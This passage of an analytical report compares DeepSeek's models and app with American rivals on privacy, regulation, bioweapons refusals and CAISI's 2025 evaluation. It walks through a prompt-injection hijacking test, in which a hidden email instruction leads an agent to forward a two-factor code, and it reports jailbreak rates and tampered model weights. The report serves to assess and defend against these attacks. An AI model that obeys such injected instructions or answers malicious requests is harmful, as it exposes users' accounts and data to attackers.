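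DeepSeek cooperated much more with South Korea's privacy regulator. It suspended its app in the country in February 2025 while the regulator investigated. According to Christakis, the company admitted its failures, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and blocked transfers to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance company behind Volcengine. It resumed service within ten weeks. The blocked transfers support NowSecure's finding that DeepSeek was sending data to ByteDance.

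Berlin's data protection commissioner said in June 2025 that DeepSeek was transferring users' data to China without the safeguards EU law requires. The commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, but both companies declined to remove it from their stores.

Christakis counts investigations of DeepSeek in 13 European jurisdictions. Regulators in Lithuania, Luxembourg and the Netherlands warned people not to enter personal or sensitive data. Greek enforcement led DeepSeek to appoint the legally required EU representative in late May 2025. But DeepSeek has not offered to store Europeans' data in Europe, and Christakis says European enforcement is at an impasse.

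Christakis attributes South Korea's success partly to its regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. South Korea's demands may also have been easier to meet, since the changes he lists there do not include moving data out of China, which is the main European concern.

Christakis also doubts the legal basis of the Berlin complaint. The EU's rules on data transfers apply when a company in Europe sends personal data to a country outside the EU. DeepSeek's users send their data straight to China, and under the EU's own guidelines the transfer rules don't apply in that situation. DeepSeek must still process data lawfully, inform its users and keep their data secure, so regulators could bring a case on those grounds. Chinese surveillance powers would then count as a security risk.

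Regulators have had difficulties even when there was a company in Europe to pursue. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and banned it from transferring data to China. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported in June that the ban was under review.

### Bans on government devices

Governments can control their own devices much more easily than they can control a foreign company. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. Australia banned it from all government devices the same month, and the Czech Republic banned its services across the public administration in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

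A US law passed in December 2025 restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It issued the order on 24 July 2026 but did not publish it until 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

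Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that DHS cited Chinese law, the location of the servers and the collection of personal data. Its sources included DeepSeek's privacy policy and NowSecure's analysis of the iPhone app. If this was the analysis from February 2025, it was 17 months old when DHS issued the order, and NowSecure advises testing every new version of an app. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security".

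The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This makes sense for products that send users' prompts to DeepSeek's servers, but the wording also appears to cover products that run DeepSeek's weights on American servers, where Chinese access to data is much less of a concern. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that agencies will find such products hard to track.

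### What changes for someone who runs the weights

NowSecure suggested that organisations could keep using DeepSeek's model by hosting it themselves or using a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. In both cases, prompts never reach DeepSeek. Critics later accused CAISI of blurring this difference between the app and the model's weights in its evaluation.

| Finding | DeepSeek's app or website | Weights hosted by a Western company | Self-hosted weights |
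|---|---|---|---|
| Chats in an open DeepSeek database | Yes, until January 2025 | No | No |
| Unencrypted device data and weak keys | iPhone app, as tested in February 2025 | No | No |
| China Mobile code at login | Website only | No | No |
| Chats stored in China | Yes | No | No |
| Malicious code in altered copies of the model | No | The host must check | The user must check |
| Weaknesses in the weights, such as poor resistance to jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

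People who use a third-party app built on DeepSeek's programming interface may not know which column applies to them. DeepSeek leaves it to the app's developer to tell them how their data is handled.

Self-hosting is also risky because a downloaded model can come with code that runs on the user's computer. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware". Christakis cites findings from two security firms. Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but found versions altered by other people that could run arbitrary code when loaded. A search for R1 on Hugging Face returned more than 1,000 altered versions, some safe and some unsafe. HiddenLayer noted that even the official release required users to allow code supplied with the model to run. A careful self-hoster would therefore download the official files, read that code and run the model on an isolated machine.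 These precautions would not fix flaws in the model's output, such as insecure code.

### How Western chatbots compare

Wiz, NowSecure and Feroot each reported on DeepSeek alone, so their results can't show whether its service was less secure than its rivals'. Western chatbots have had similar failures. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. In July 2024 a developer showed that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations unencrypted on the computer, and OpenAI then fixed the problem.

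Regulators have also acted against Western companies. The Garante blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, also as an emergency measure, and lifted the block about a month later after OpenAI made changes. Its quick action against DeepSeek therefore wasn't special treatment for Chinese companies. Outside AI, the Irish commission fined Google €403 million in September 2026 for breaking EU rules on location data, after a six-year investigation (*Google fined €403m by DPC over GDPR violations*, 2026).

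These cases show that poor security and unlawful data handling are not unique to Chinese firms, but they don't show how common the problems are among Chinese firms compared with others. To find out, a tester would have to install the current DeepSeek, Kimi, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps on identical phones, record their traffic in the same week and score them by the same criteria. DeepSeek might do no worse than the others, but its users' chats would still be on servers in China, where even a well-built app can't protect them from a legal demand.

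## Anthropic's bioweapons test of DeepSeek

In early February 2025, shortly after Cisco published its jailbreak results, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model freely gave out information about biological weapons. Anthropic develops the Claude models, which compete with DeepSeek's. Running DeepSeek's model on a private computer avoids the data problems of its app, but would not stop the model from giving out this information.

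### What Amodei said

Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

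"I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," he continued, though he thought they might be later that year or the next. He called DeepSeek's staff talented engineers and мost hoped they would work for an American company. Otherwise, he wanted them to take seriously the misuse of AI and the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. Earlier in the interview, he had said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

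Amodei did not give the model version or any scores, and he did not name the models he was comparing DeepSeek's with. He also didn't say whether Anthropic had used DeepSeek's own service, which has a filter, or a copy of the weights. Because he didn't say how many questions Anthropic had asked, "no blocks" could have meant no refusals in ten questions or in a thousand.

A month later, Anthropic (2025) told the White House science office that the model was R1 and described the result more mildly, saying that R1 had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. Academic testers also found that R1 resisted some direct requests, though *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* reports that the safety of DeepSeek's models differed considerably between Chinese and English. Anthropic's questions may have been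 more technical than the blunt requests in public test sets, and so less likely to trigger a trained refusal.

### The figures Anthropic released later

Anthropic published test results in June 2025, when Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, testified to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) covered both the original R1 and R1-0528, an update DeepSeek released in late May. The refusal test used 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that experts had rated as concerning. Separate tests measured skills related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens.

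| Model | Refusals, out of 24 | Pathogen test score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not published | About 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 | About 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not published | About 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 or 13 | Over 80 |

(Clark gave 13 and 12 as the refusals of the two Claude 4 models, without saying which was which.)

The test had only 24 questions, so R1-0528's true refusal rate could be from about 5% to 37%. The gap between it and Claude is still probably real. If R1-0528 and the Claude model with 12 refusals were equally likely to refuse, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

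But Claude answered about half of the questions too. Representative Haley Stevens seems to have missed this, because her written question after the hearing described Claude as consistently refusing the requests that R1 answered. Clark (2025) repeated the figures in his reply, in *Questions for the Record*, but did not correct her. In his testimony, he had called 50% the expected refusal threshold for such dangerous content, but he didn't explain why half was the right standard. One Claude model refused exactly 50% of the questions and the other barely more.

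Counting refusals is also a crude way to measure safety, because a model can respond without giving harmful help. In DeepSeek's own general safety test, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 3.6% of the questions and R1, without its filter, declined 5.6%. Yet Claude gave unsafe answers less than half as often as R1, because it more often replied with a warning or a harmless answer. Some of the 20 questions that R1-0528 didn't refuse may therefore have produced harmless answers, as may some of the 11 or 12 that Claude didn't refuse.

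### Refusals and usefulness

Amodei's remark is mainly about compliance, the first factor in the decomposition of misuse risk. Taken literally, "no blocks whatsoever" means that factor is 1. The second factor, usefulness, could still be close to zero. Anthropic's tests are meant to measure usefulness by checking for information that is hard to find elsewhere, but Amodei didn't say how often DeepSeek's answers contained any. He thought current models weren't dangerous, which suggests the answers rarely did. Anthropic also told the White House that it had found no direct national security capabilities in R1, which supports this reading.

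Clark's figures allow a rough comparison, if the pathogen score stands in for usefulness:

- R1-0528: 20/24 × 0.22 ≈ 0.18
- Claude Sonnet 4: at least 11/24 × 0.80 ≈ 0.37

These are not real probabilities, because the two tests used different questions and a score of 80 out of 100 doesn't mean that 80% of a model's answers would help an attacker. But the calculation shows how Claude could refuse three times as often as R1-0528 and still be more useful to an attacker.

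Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so it can add filters and ban users. R1's weights are public, so a determined attacker could alter the model to comply with almost any request, even if DeepSeek had trained it to refuse everything. Better refusals, which Amodei's criticism implied DeepSeek should have added, would mostly have stopped casual users.

In the interview, Amodei played down the importance of open weights, arguing that a model's power matters most and that a weak model isn't concerning whether or not its weights are public. By that standard, R1's capability matters much more than its refusals, and Clark's testimony suggests that capability was modest. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did no better than the Claude model of October 2024. The exception was the hardest questions from one test about biological weaponization, on which the R1 models beat both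 human experts and the newest Claude models. Clark gave no scores for those questions.

He told the committee in his opening statement that systems like DeepSeek's "exhibit the same risks" as Anthropic's, without the protections. His scores don't fit that claim well. In his written answers in September, he said more precisely that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks.

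### R1 on the Virology Capabilities Test

Outside Anthropic, the best-known measure of R1's biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments. This knowledge usually comes from practice and is useful to legitimate researchers and potentially to attackers. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material.

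According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model's results on the test, 172 of the 279 questions require images. That leaves 107 for a text-only model such as R1. Experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly.

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives R1's score on text-only questions as 38.6% and the human average as 22.6%. The small difference between the two human averages may come from revisions to the test. With about 100 questions, R1's true rate could be from about 29% to 48%, so its lead over the experts is unlikely to be due to chance.

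Remler overstates the test results in concluding that R1 can troubleshoot laboratory procedures and reason about pathogens at a level above trained virologists. R1 got more than 60% of the questions wrong, and a novice would have trouble telling its good advice from its bad. A virologist who is stuck can look at the experiment, ask a colleague and try again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that the VCT measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

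Western models scored at least as well on tests of biological knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared several models on four SecureBio tests, including the VCT. OpenAI's o3 scored about the same on average as a version of the company's open-weight model that the researchers had made as capable as possible in biology. That version scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528, even when R1-0528 could browse the web. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, so R1-0528 was probably below it too.

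*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports similar results. R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini were both among the strongest models at troubleshooting biological protocols. The report counts this skill against a model's safety, so both received low safety scores.

These narrow gaps are hard to reconcile with Clark's figures, in which Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost four times as high as R1-0528. The tests may measure different things, since answering a question about a failed experiment takes less planning than working out how to design or acquire a pathogen. Anthropic's staff may also have been better at getting good results from their own models than from DeepSeek's. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the questions and the test set-up.

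### From correct answers to real help

Even a model that outscores experts might not help an attacker much. The relevant quantity is uplift, or how much better people do with the model than with the resources they already have. Testers can measure uplift by giving the model to one group but not another and comparing the groups' work.

Anthropic ran a human uplift trial on Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group used only basic internet resources. The other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals wouldn't obscure its capabilities. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

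A trial like this on R1 would measure the danger much better than counting refusals would. It would still test only written plans, and carrying them out takes materials and laboratory skill. Wallace and colleagues found that models were much worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) question whether developers' tests capture an amateur's real chances of making a weapon.

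Anthropic's assessment of its own models changed quickly in 2025. In February, Amodei predicted that models might become dangerous later that year. In March, *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that the company's models were near or above expert level in some areas of biology but below its thresholds for substantially higher national security risk. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections under its safety framework. It described these as precautionary and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological weapons.

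In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, worried about what would happen when open-weight developers caught up. He agreed that R1 was not yet highly capable in this area. But he pointed out that DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months of o1's preview, and that nobody could recall or restrict a downloadable model as capable as Opus 4. He acknowledged that few people want to carry out biological attacks, and that the materials might be harder to get than Anthropic believed.

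Refusal rates can change even faster than capabilities. Remler reports that the share of harmful biology questions refused on one benchmark fell from 98% to 6% across successive models from the Chinese company Tencent, and from 96% to 7% across ByteDance's. Refusals recovered after public benchmarks exposed the drop, and Remler infers that developers were patching their models to improve their scores. The timing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it. A result for R1 is therefore weak evidence of how a later Chinese model will respond. CAISI tested the biology safeguards of newer Chinese models in 2026.

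### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei argued for tighter export controls in the same interview. He wanted the US to ban sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which were still legal, and to aim for a two-year lead in AI. Anthropic's submission to the White House and Clark's testimony both combined the R1 result with a similar case for export controls. An unguarded Chinese model makes these policies easier to defend. Adler, who took the warning seriously, also noted that Anthropic had some incentive to give it.

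In Anthropic's defence, it runs these tests on its own models too. TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) described the DeepSeek test as part of the company's routine evaluations. Anthropic has also published results that make Claude look bad, such as the "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to support parts of bioweapons development, which it reported in its submission to the White House. It also said that DeepSeek's model wasn't dangerous, which it would have had little reason to do if it were only trying to discredit a rival.

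The incentive more likely affected which results Anthropic emphasised. DeepSeek looked worse than Claude on refusals, but Claude showed more potential for harm on most of the capability tests. Amodei gave listeners a strong verdict on refusals and only a general remark about capability.

Clark argued that national security tests should stay private so that developers can't train their models to pass them. Publishing the questions could also help an attacker. Neither concern applies to the number of questions or the scores, some of which Anthropic released in June.

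In its submission to the US government, OpenAI criticized DeepSeek mainly over state control, privacy and intellectual property, while Anthropic's submission focused on biosecurity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

### DeepSeek's published safety results

DeepSeek does not appear to have answered Amodei publicly. In his written answers of 10 September 2025, Clark complained that the company hadn't disclosed what safety testing, if any, it did before releasing models. A week later, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek added clarifications about safety in response to the reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek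 Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its own models' safety risks.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports an average safety score across six public benchmarks, on subjects such as social bias, self-harm and violence. DeepSeek's own test set covers 28 kinds of harm, and the table shows results for the group covering illegal and criminal behaviour.

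| System | Average safety score, six benchmarks (out of 100) | Unsafe answers on illegal and criminal behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 95.0 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 85.9 | 28.9 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6 | 14.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.6 | 12.3 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 92.2 | 22.5 |

The filter affects the average only through HarmBench, the one benchmark of the six for which DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without it. The company also translated its questions into 50 languages. In that multilingual test, R1 scored 74.2% for safety without the filter, about the same as GPT-4o, and 85.9% with it, close to Claude's 88.3%.

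None of this settles whether Amodei was right. The paper's description of its test categories mentions terrorism, drugs and cybercrime but not biological weapons. The only specific reference to such material is in the filter's instructions, which list "controlled biochemicals" among dangerous items. DeepSeek also didn't measure how much R1 could help someone make a weapon. R1 could do reasonably well on these general tests and still answer nearly every expert question about pathogens. As of June 2026, Remler had found no technical paper on any Chinese model that mentioned testing for biological risks.

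## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, released on 30 September 2025, covered coding, hacking skill, cost, security, censorship and popularity, whereas Anthropic had published a handful of scores, most of them on biology. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

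### The models and the benchmarks

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: the original R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, the most capable of the three. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

CAISI used 19 benchmarks in the evaluation. Thirteen measured performance, which CAISI defined to include hacking skill. Some benchmarks were public, such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

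NIST's list of findings does not cover biological or chemical weapons, what the models tend to do unprompted, or DeepSeek's app and its handling of data. According to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*, NIST described the results as preliminary and limited to specific testing conditions.

CAISI's choice of American models also affects the results. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made the two models that best resisted Cisco's jailbreaks in January 2025. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, noted that they did not include xAI's Grok. Cisco later found one version of Grok far easier to jailbreak in conversation than any Claude model. CAISI's figures for "U.S. models" therefore cover only two relatively careful American developers.

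The table combines NIST's figures with others from the full report, as reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking: tried to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Hijacking: wrote phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading American model) |
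| Jailbreaking: answered malicious requests | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Cybench: exercises solved | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| SWE-bench Verified: bugs fixed | 55% | 63–67% |

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

### The hijacking test

CAISI had already run hijacking tests with AgentDojo, a public testing framework, and had released its improvements for others to use, NIST explained in an earlier account. A test of this kind has four steps:

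1. The testers set up a simulated workplace with invented emails and files, and give the model tools to read and act on them.
2. They give the model an ordinary task, as a user would.
3. They hide an attacker's instruction in something the model will read while doing the task.
4. They check whether the model carried out the attacker's instruction.

For example, the user might ask for a summary of the morning's emails. One email contains an instruction for the agent to find the latest two-factor code, the short number a website sends to confirm a login, and forward it to an outside address. A secure agent summarises the email without following the instruction. If the agent is hijacked, it sends the code, and the attacker can use it to get into the user's account.

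In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login credentials. R1-0528 was the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models, but it was still, on average, 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions.

If CAISI calculated the multiple by dividing one average rate by another, the American average was at most about 8%, because no rate can exceed 100%. The ratio varies between individual tests. It was about nine in the test with rates of 37% against 4%, and it can't be calculated for the test with rates of 48% against zero.

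The difference matters most over repeated attempts, since attackers can send more than one email. If attempts are independent and each has a 4% chance of success, an attacker needs 17 to have an even chance of getting a code. At 37%, two attempts give a 60% chance. An agent that reads hundreds of messages from strangers every week would not be safe at either rate, though an attacker would need many more attempts against the American models.

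V3.1 was DeepSeek's best model overall but was easier to hijack than R1-0528. Greater capability did not mean better security in the public hijacking contest either.

The results also depend on which attacks CAISI used. NIST had warned that testers need to tailor attacks to each model, because a new system may resist every known attack and still have weaknesses of its own. NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation doesn't say how far CAISI tailored its attacks. If CAISI relied on well-known attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained their models to resist, the gap would look larger than it is. Tailored attacks can work on American systems too. OpenAI reported that CAISI broke into one of its agent products by combining ordinary software flaws with a hijacking attack, which succeeded about half the time.

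But CAISI's analysis of the contest gives a reason to expect a real gap. Attacks that worked on the more secure models often worked on the less secure ones, while the reverse was much less common. A new way to hijack GPT-5 would therefore probably work on a less secure model. Tailored attacks would raise the hijacking rates for American models without necessarily making DeepSeek look secure.

### The jailbreak test

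CAISI tested whether users could get the models to respond to openly malicious requests by using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, and the American models responded to 8%.

Ticong reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers on subjects such as phishing and malware in 95% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. NIST's figure of 94% for DeepSeek is just below Ticong's range, so the two figures may measure different things, but the gap between the DeepSeek and American models is about the same in both accounts.

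Refusals are easier to interpret when requests are openly malicious. A security engineer and a criminal might both ask how a piece of malware works, and a model that refuses the engineer is unhelpful. If the request states a criminal purpose, the model should clearly refuse.

CAISI's 94% figure applies to one effective jailbreak technique, and R1-0528 would do better against an average one. In the Chinese FlagEval tests, most jailbreak prompts failed against the same model. CAISI's figure is the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, because such an attacker will look for the technique that works best.

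A fair comparison would let the attacker use the most effective jailbreak for each model, as CAISI did in its 2026 tests of cyber safeguards after trying 30 public jailbreaks (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). NIST's summary of the 2025 evaluation mentions only "a common jailbreaking technique". If the American developers had already blocked that technique, another one might have worked on their models more than 8% of the time.

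The 94% figure also measures only whether DeepSeek complied, and a compliant answer may be useless. CAISI acknowledged this problem in 2026, when it began to measure how much relevant detail an answer contained. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. Ticong describes DeepSeek's answers as detailed, which suggests that they did more than agree to help, but doesn't show that the malware would have worked.

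### Comparing bare weights with a filtered service

Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models from their weights on its own machines. That can't be right for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, because their developers don't release the weights.

The 2025 evaluation probably used CAISI's usual testing setup, which CAISI described in its GLM-5.2 assessment. In that setup, CAISI accesses the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services and, for the security and safeguard tests, leaves on the protections that ordinary customers get. It downloads the Chinese models and runs them on its own servers without adding protections. CAISI warned that results for the Chinese models might differ if they were tested through an online service, especially on security and safeguards.

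If so, the jailbreak test compared R1-0528's trained refusals alone with the trained refusals of models such as Opus 4 plus any filters around them. CAISI would have counted any request that a filter blocked as a success for the American model.

In DeepSeek's own tests of the original R1, the company's filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 95%. If it worked equally well against CAISI's technique, the success rate for R1-0528 would fall from 94% to about 5%, below the American average. DeepSeek seems to consider such protection necessary. According to Parameter, a technology news site, the company described R1 in its own study as "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls.

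That calculation is probably too favorable to DeepSeek, because the company tested its filter on jailbreaks it had collected itself. *Security Stress Test* reports that when FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API in 2026, one method worked 99.6% of the time. V4 Pro is a much later model, and DeepSeek may not filter the API as it filters the app, but the result shows that using DeepSeek's service doesn't guarantee an effective filter.

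Within CAISI's evaluation, gpt-oss is the best check on whether filters explain the gap between DeepSeek and the American models, because anyone running its weights also gets the model without a filter. NIST gives only an average for the American models in the jailbreak test. If gpt-oss was in that test and Ticong's range of 5% to 12% includes it, the model complied at most 12% of the time without a filter, and filters can't explain most of the gap. The hijacking comparison may not include gpt-oss at all, because NIST compares DeepSeek there with American "frontier" models, whereas for jailbreaking it uses American "reference" models.

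Cisco's tests in November 2025 provide a like-for-like comparison. Chang and colleagues attacked both V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight model.

| Comparison | DeepSeek (%) | American (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, one jailbreak technique: R1-0528 and the American average | 94 | 8 | 11.8 |
| Cisco, single prompts: V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b | 18.1 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Cisco, conversations: V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b | 79.7 | 39.7 | 2.0 |

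DeepSeek did worse in all three comparisons, so filters are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The ratio is much smaller in Cisco's tests, possibly because neither model had a filter, but Cisco also used different attacks and requests, so these figures can't show how much of CAISI's gap came from filters.

CAISI could measure the effect of DeepSeek's filter by testing R1-0528 both as bare weights and through DeepSeek's service. It could then test R1-0528 and gpt-oss behind the same independent filter to measure the difference in the models' own training. CAISI could not do the same with GPT-5 unless OpenAI gave it access to a version without filters. That may be possible, since CAISI used versions of some American models with such filters switched off for its capability tests in 2026.

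Filters probably matter less for hijacking. A filter can recognise a request for malware because the request itself looks harmful. An instruction to forward an email looks like ordinary office work, so a filter would have to detect that the user never asked for it. Much of an agent's resistance to hijacking therefore has to come from the model's training or from limits on the agent's tools.

Many companies choose between paying for GPT-5, with whatever protections OpenAI runs, and downloading R1-0528, with none. CAISI's comparison is useful to them because it measures the combined effect of training and filters. It is much less useful for judging how carefully DeepSeek trained its models, and it doesn't show how the DeepSeek app would respond.

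### Capability and cost

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where NIST reports that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. iHLS puts the difference at up to 80%. Both figures roughly match the scores. The top American model fixed about 22% more bugs on SWE-bench Verified (67% against DeepSeek's 55%), and GPT-5 solved about 85% more exercises than V3.1 on Cybench (74% against 40%). The American models had a slight lead in mathematics, and the two countries' models were about level on science and general knowledge.

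Models can sometimes look up answers to public benchmarks online, but this affected GPT-5's Cybench score only slightly. In a separate analysis, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench exercise this way, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if all three were different exercises and GPT-5 would otherwise have failed them every time, its score would drop by only 7.5 percentage points, to about 67%.

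CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for a similar level of performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. (Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies GPT-5-mini as the cheaper model.) The comparison is by task, because the cost of a task depends on both the price per token, the unit of text that developers charge for, and the number of tokens the model uses:

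cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

For example, if a model priced at $1 per million tokens uses three million tokens on a task, the task costs $3. A model priced at $2 per million that uses only one million tokens on the same task costs $2, so developers who compared only list prices would choose the more expensive option.

The 35% figure depends on CAISI's choice to compare V3.1 with a small American model and on the prices at the time. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI explained the comparison and acknowledged its limits. The figure doesn't apply to people who run V3.1 on their own hardware, since they pay for machines and electricity instead of tokens.

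### Adoption

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the evaluation. Such rapid growth is easy from a low base, and DeepSeek was little known before it released R1 in January.

DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Ticong reports that this was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month, which implies about 78 million queries for that model.

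CAISI also counted derivatives, which are altered versions of a model that other people make and upload. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reproduces the relevant page of the report. By February 2025, derivatives of Chinese models outnumbered derivatives of American ones on Hugging Face. Alibaba's models alone had more than those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. On these measures, Chinese developers led among open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's headline that DeepSeek lagged in adoption. The headline would make more sense if the comparison included closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

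Nobody can measure the use of open-weight models precisely. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that people can run them on any suitable computer, so no single source covers all of their use. A company might download a model once and serve a million customers, or download it a thousand times for automated tests.

### Hartford's criticisms

Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the US government was trying to protect American companies from free competition. The commerce secretary had helped his case by presenting the results as proof of American dominance. Hartford has an interest in the matter because he depends on other developers releasing their weights to make Dolphin, a series of models he describes as uncensored.

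Hartford stressed that CAISI had found no malicious code, spyware or hidden backdoors in DeepSeek's weights, mostly to answer rumours that had spread online after the report came out. NIST's findings support him, since they include no such discovery and no accusation that DeepSeek planted anything. CAISI's security results concern manipulation by outsiders, which a model can be vulnerable to even if its developer intended no harm.

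Hartford invited readers to run the weights at home and watch their network traffic, predicting they would see no data leave the machine. This is a good test of whether the software secretly contacts a server. It can't rule out a backdoor in the model's behaviour, such as a tendency to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears, because that would show up in the model's output, not the traffic.

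Hartford accused NIST of deliberately blurring the differences between DeepSeek's own service, self-hosted weights and copies hosted by other companies. He is right that these carry very different privacy risks. NIST's summary warns of risks to consumers and national security without specifying which of the three it means, and it includes downloads of the weights in the same discussion.

This confusion doesn't affect the test results, because CAISI appears to have run the weights itself, and the weaknesses it measured are present wherever the weights are run. Hartford's claim that no data leaves the user's machine holds for a plain chatbot but not for an agent with access to email. If someone hijacks that agent, it can send out passwords even when the model runs on the user's own computer. The tests provide less support for the warning to consumers, because most of them would use DeepSeek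 through its app, and results from the bare weights are weak evidence of how the app's filter would perform.

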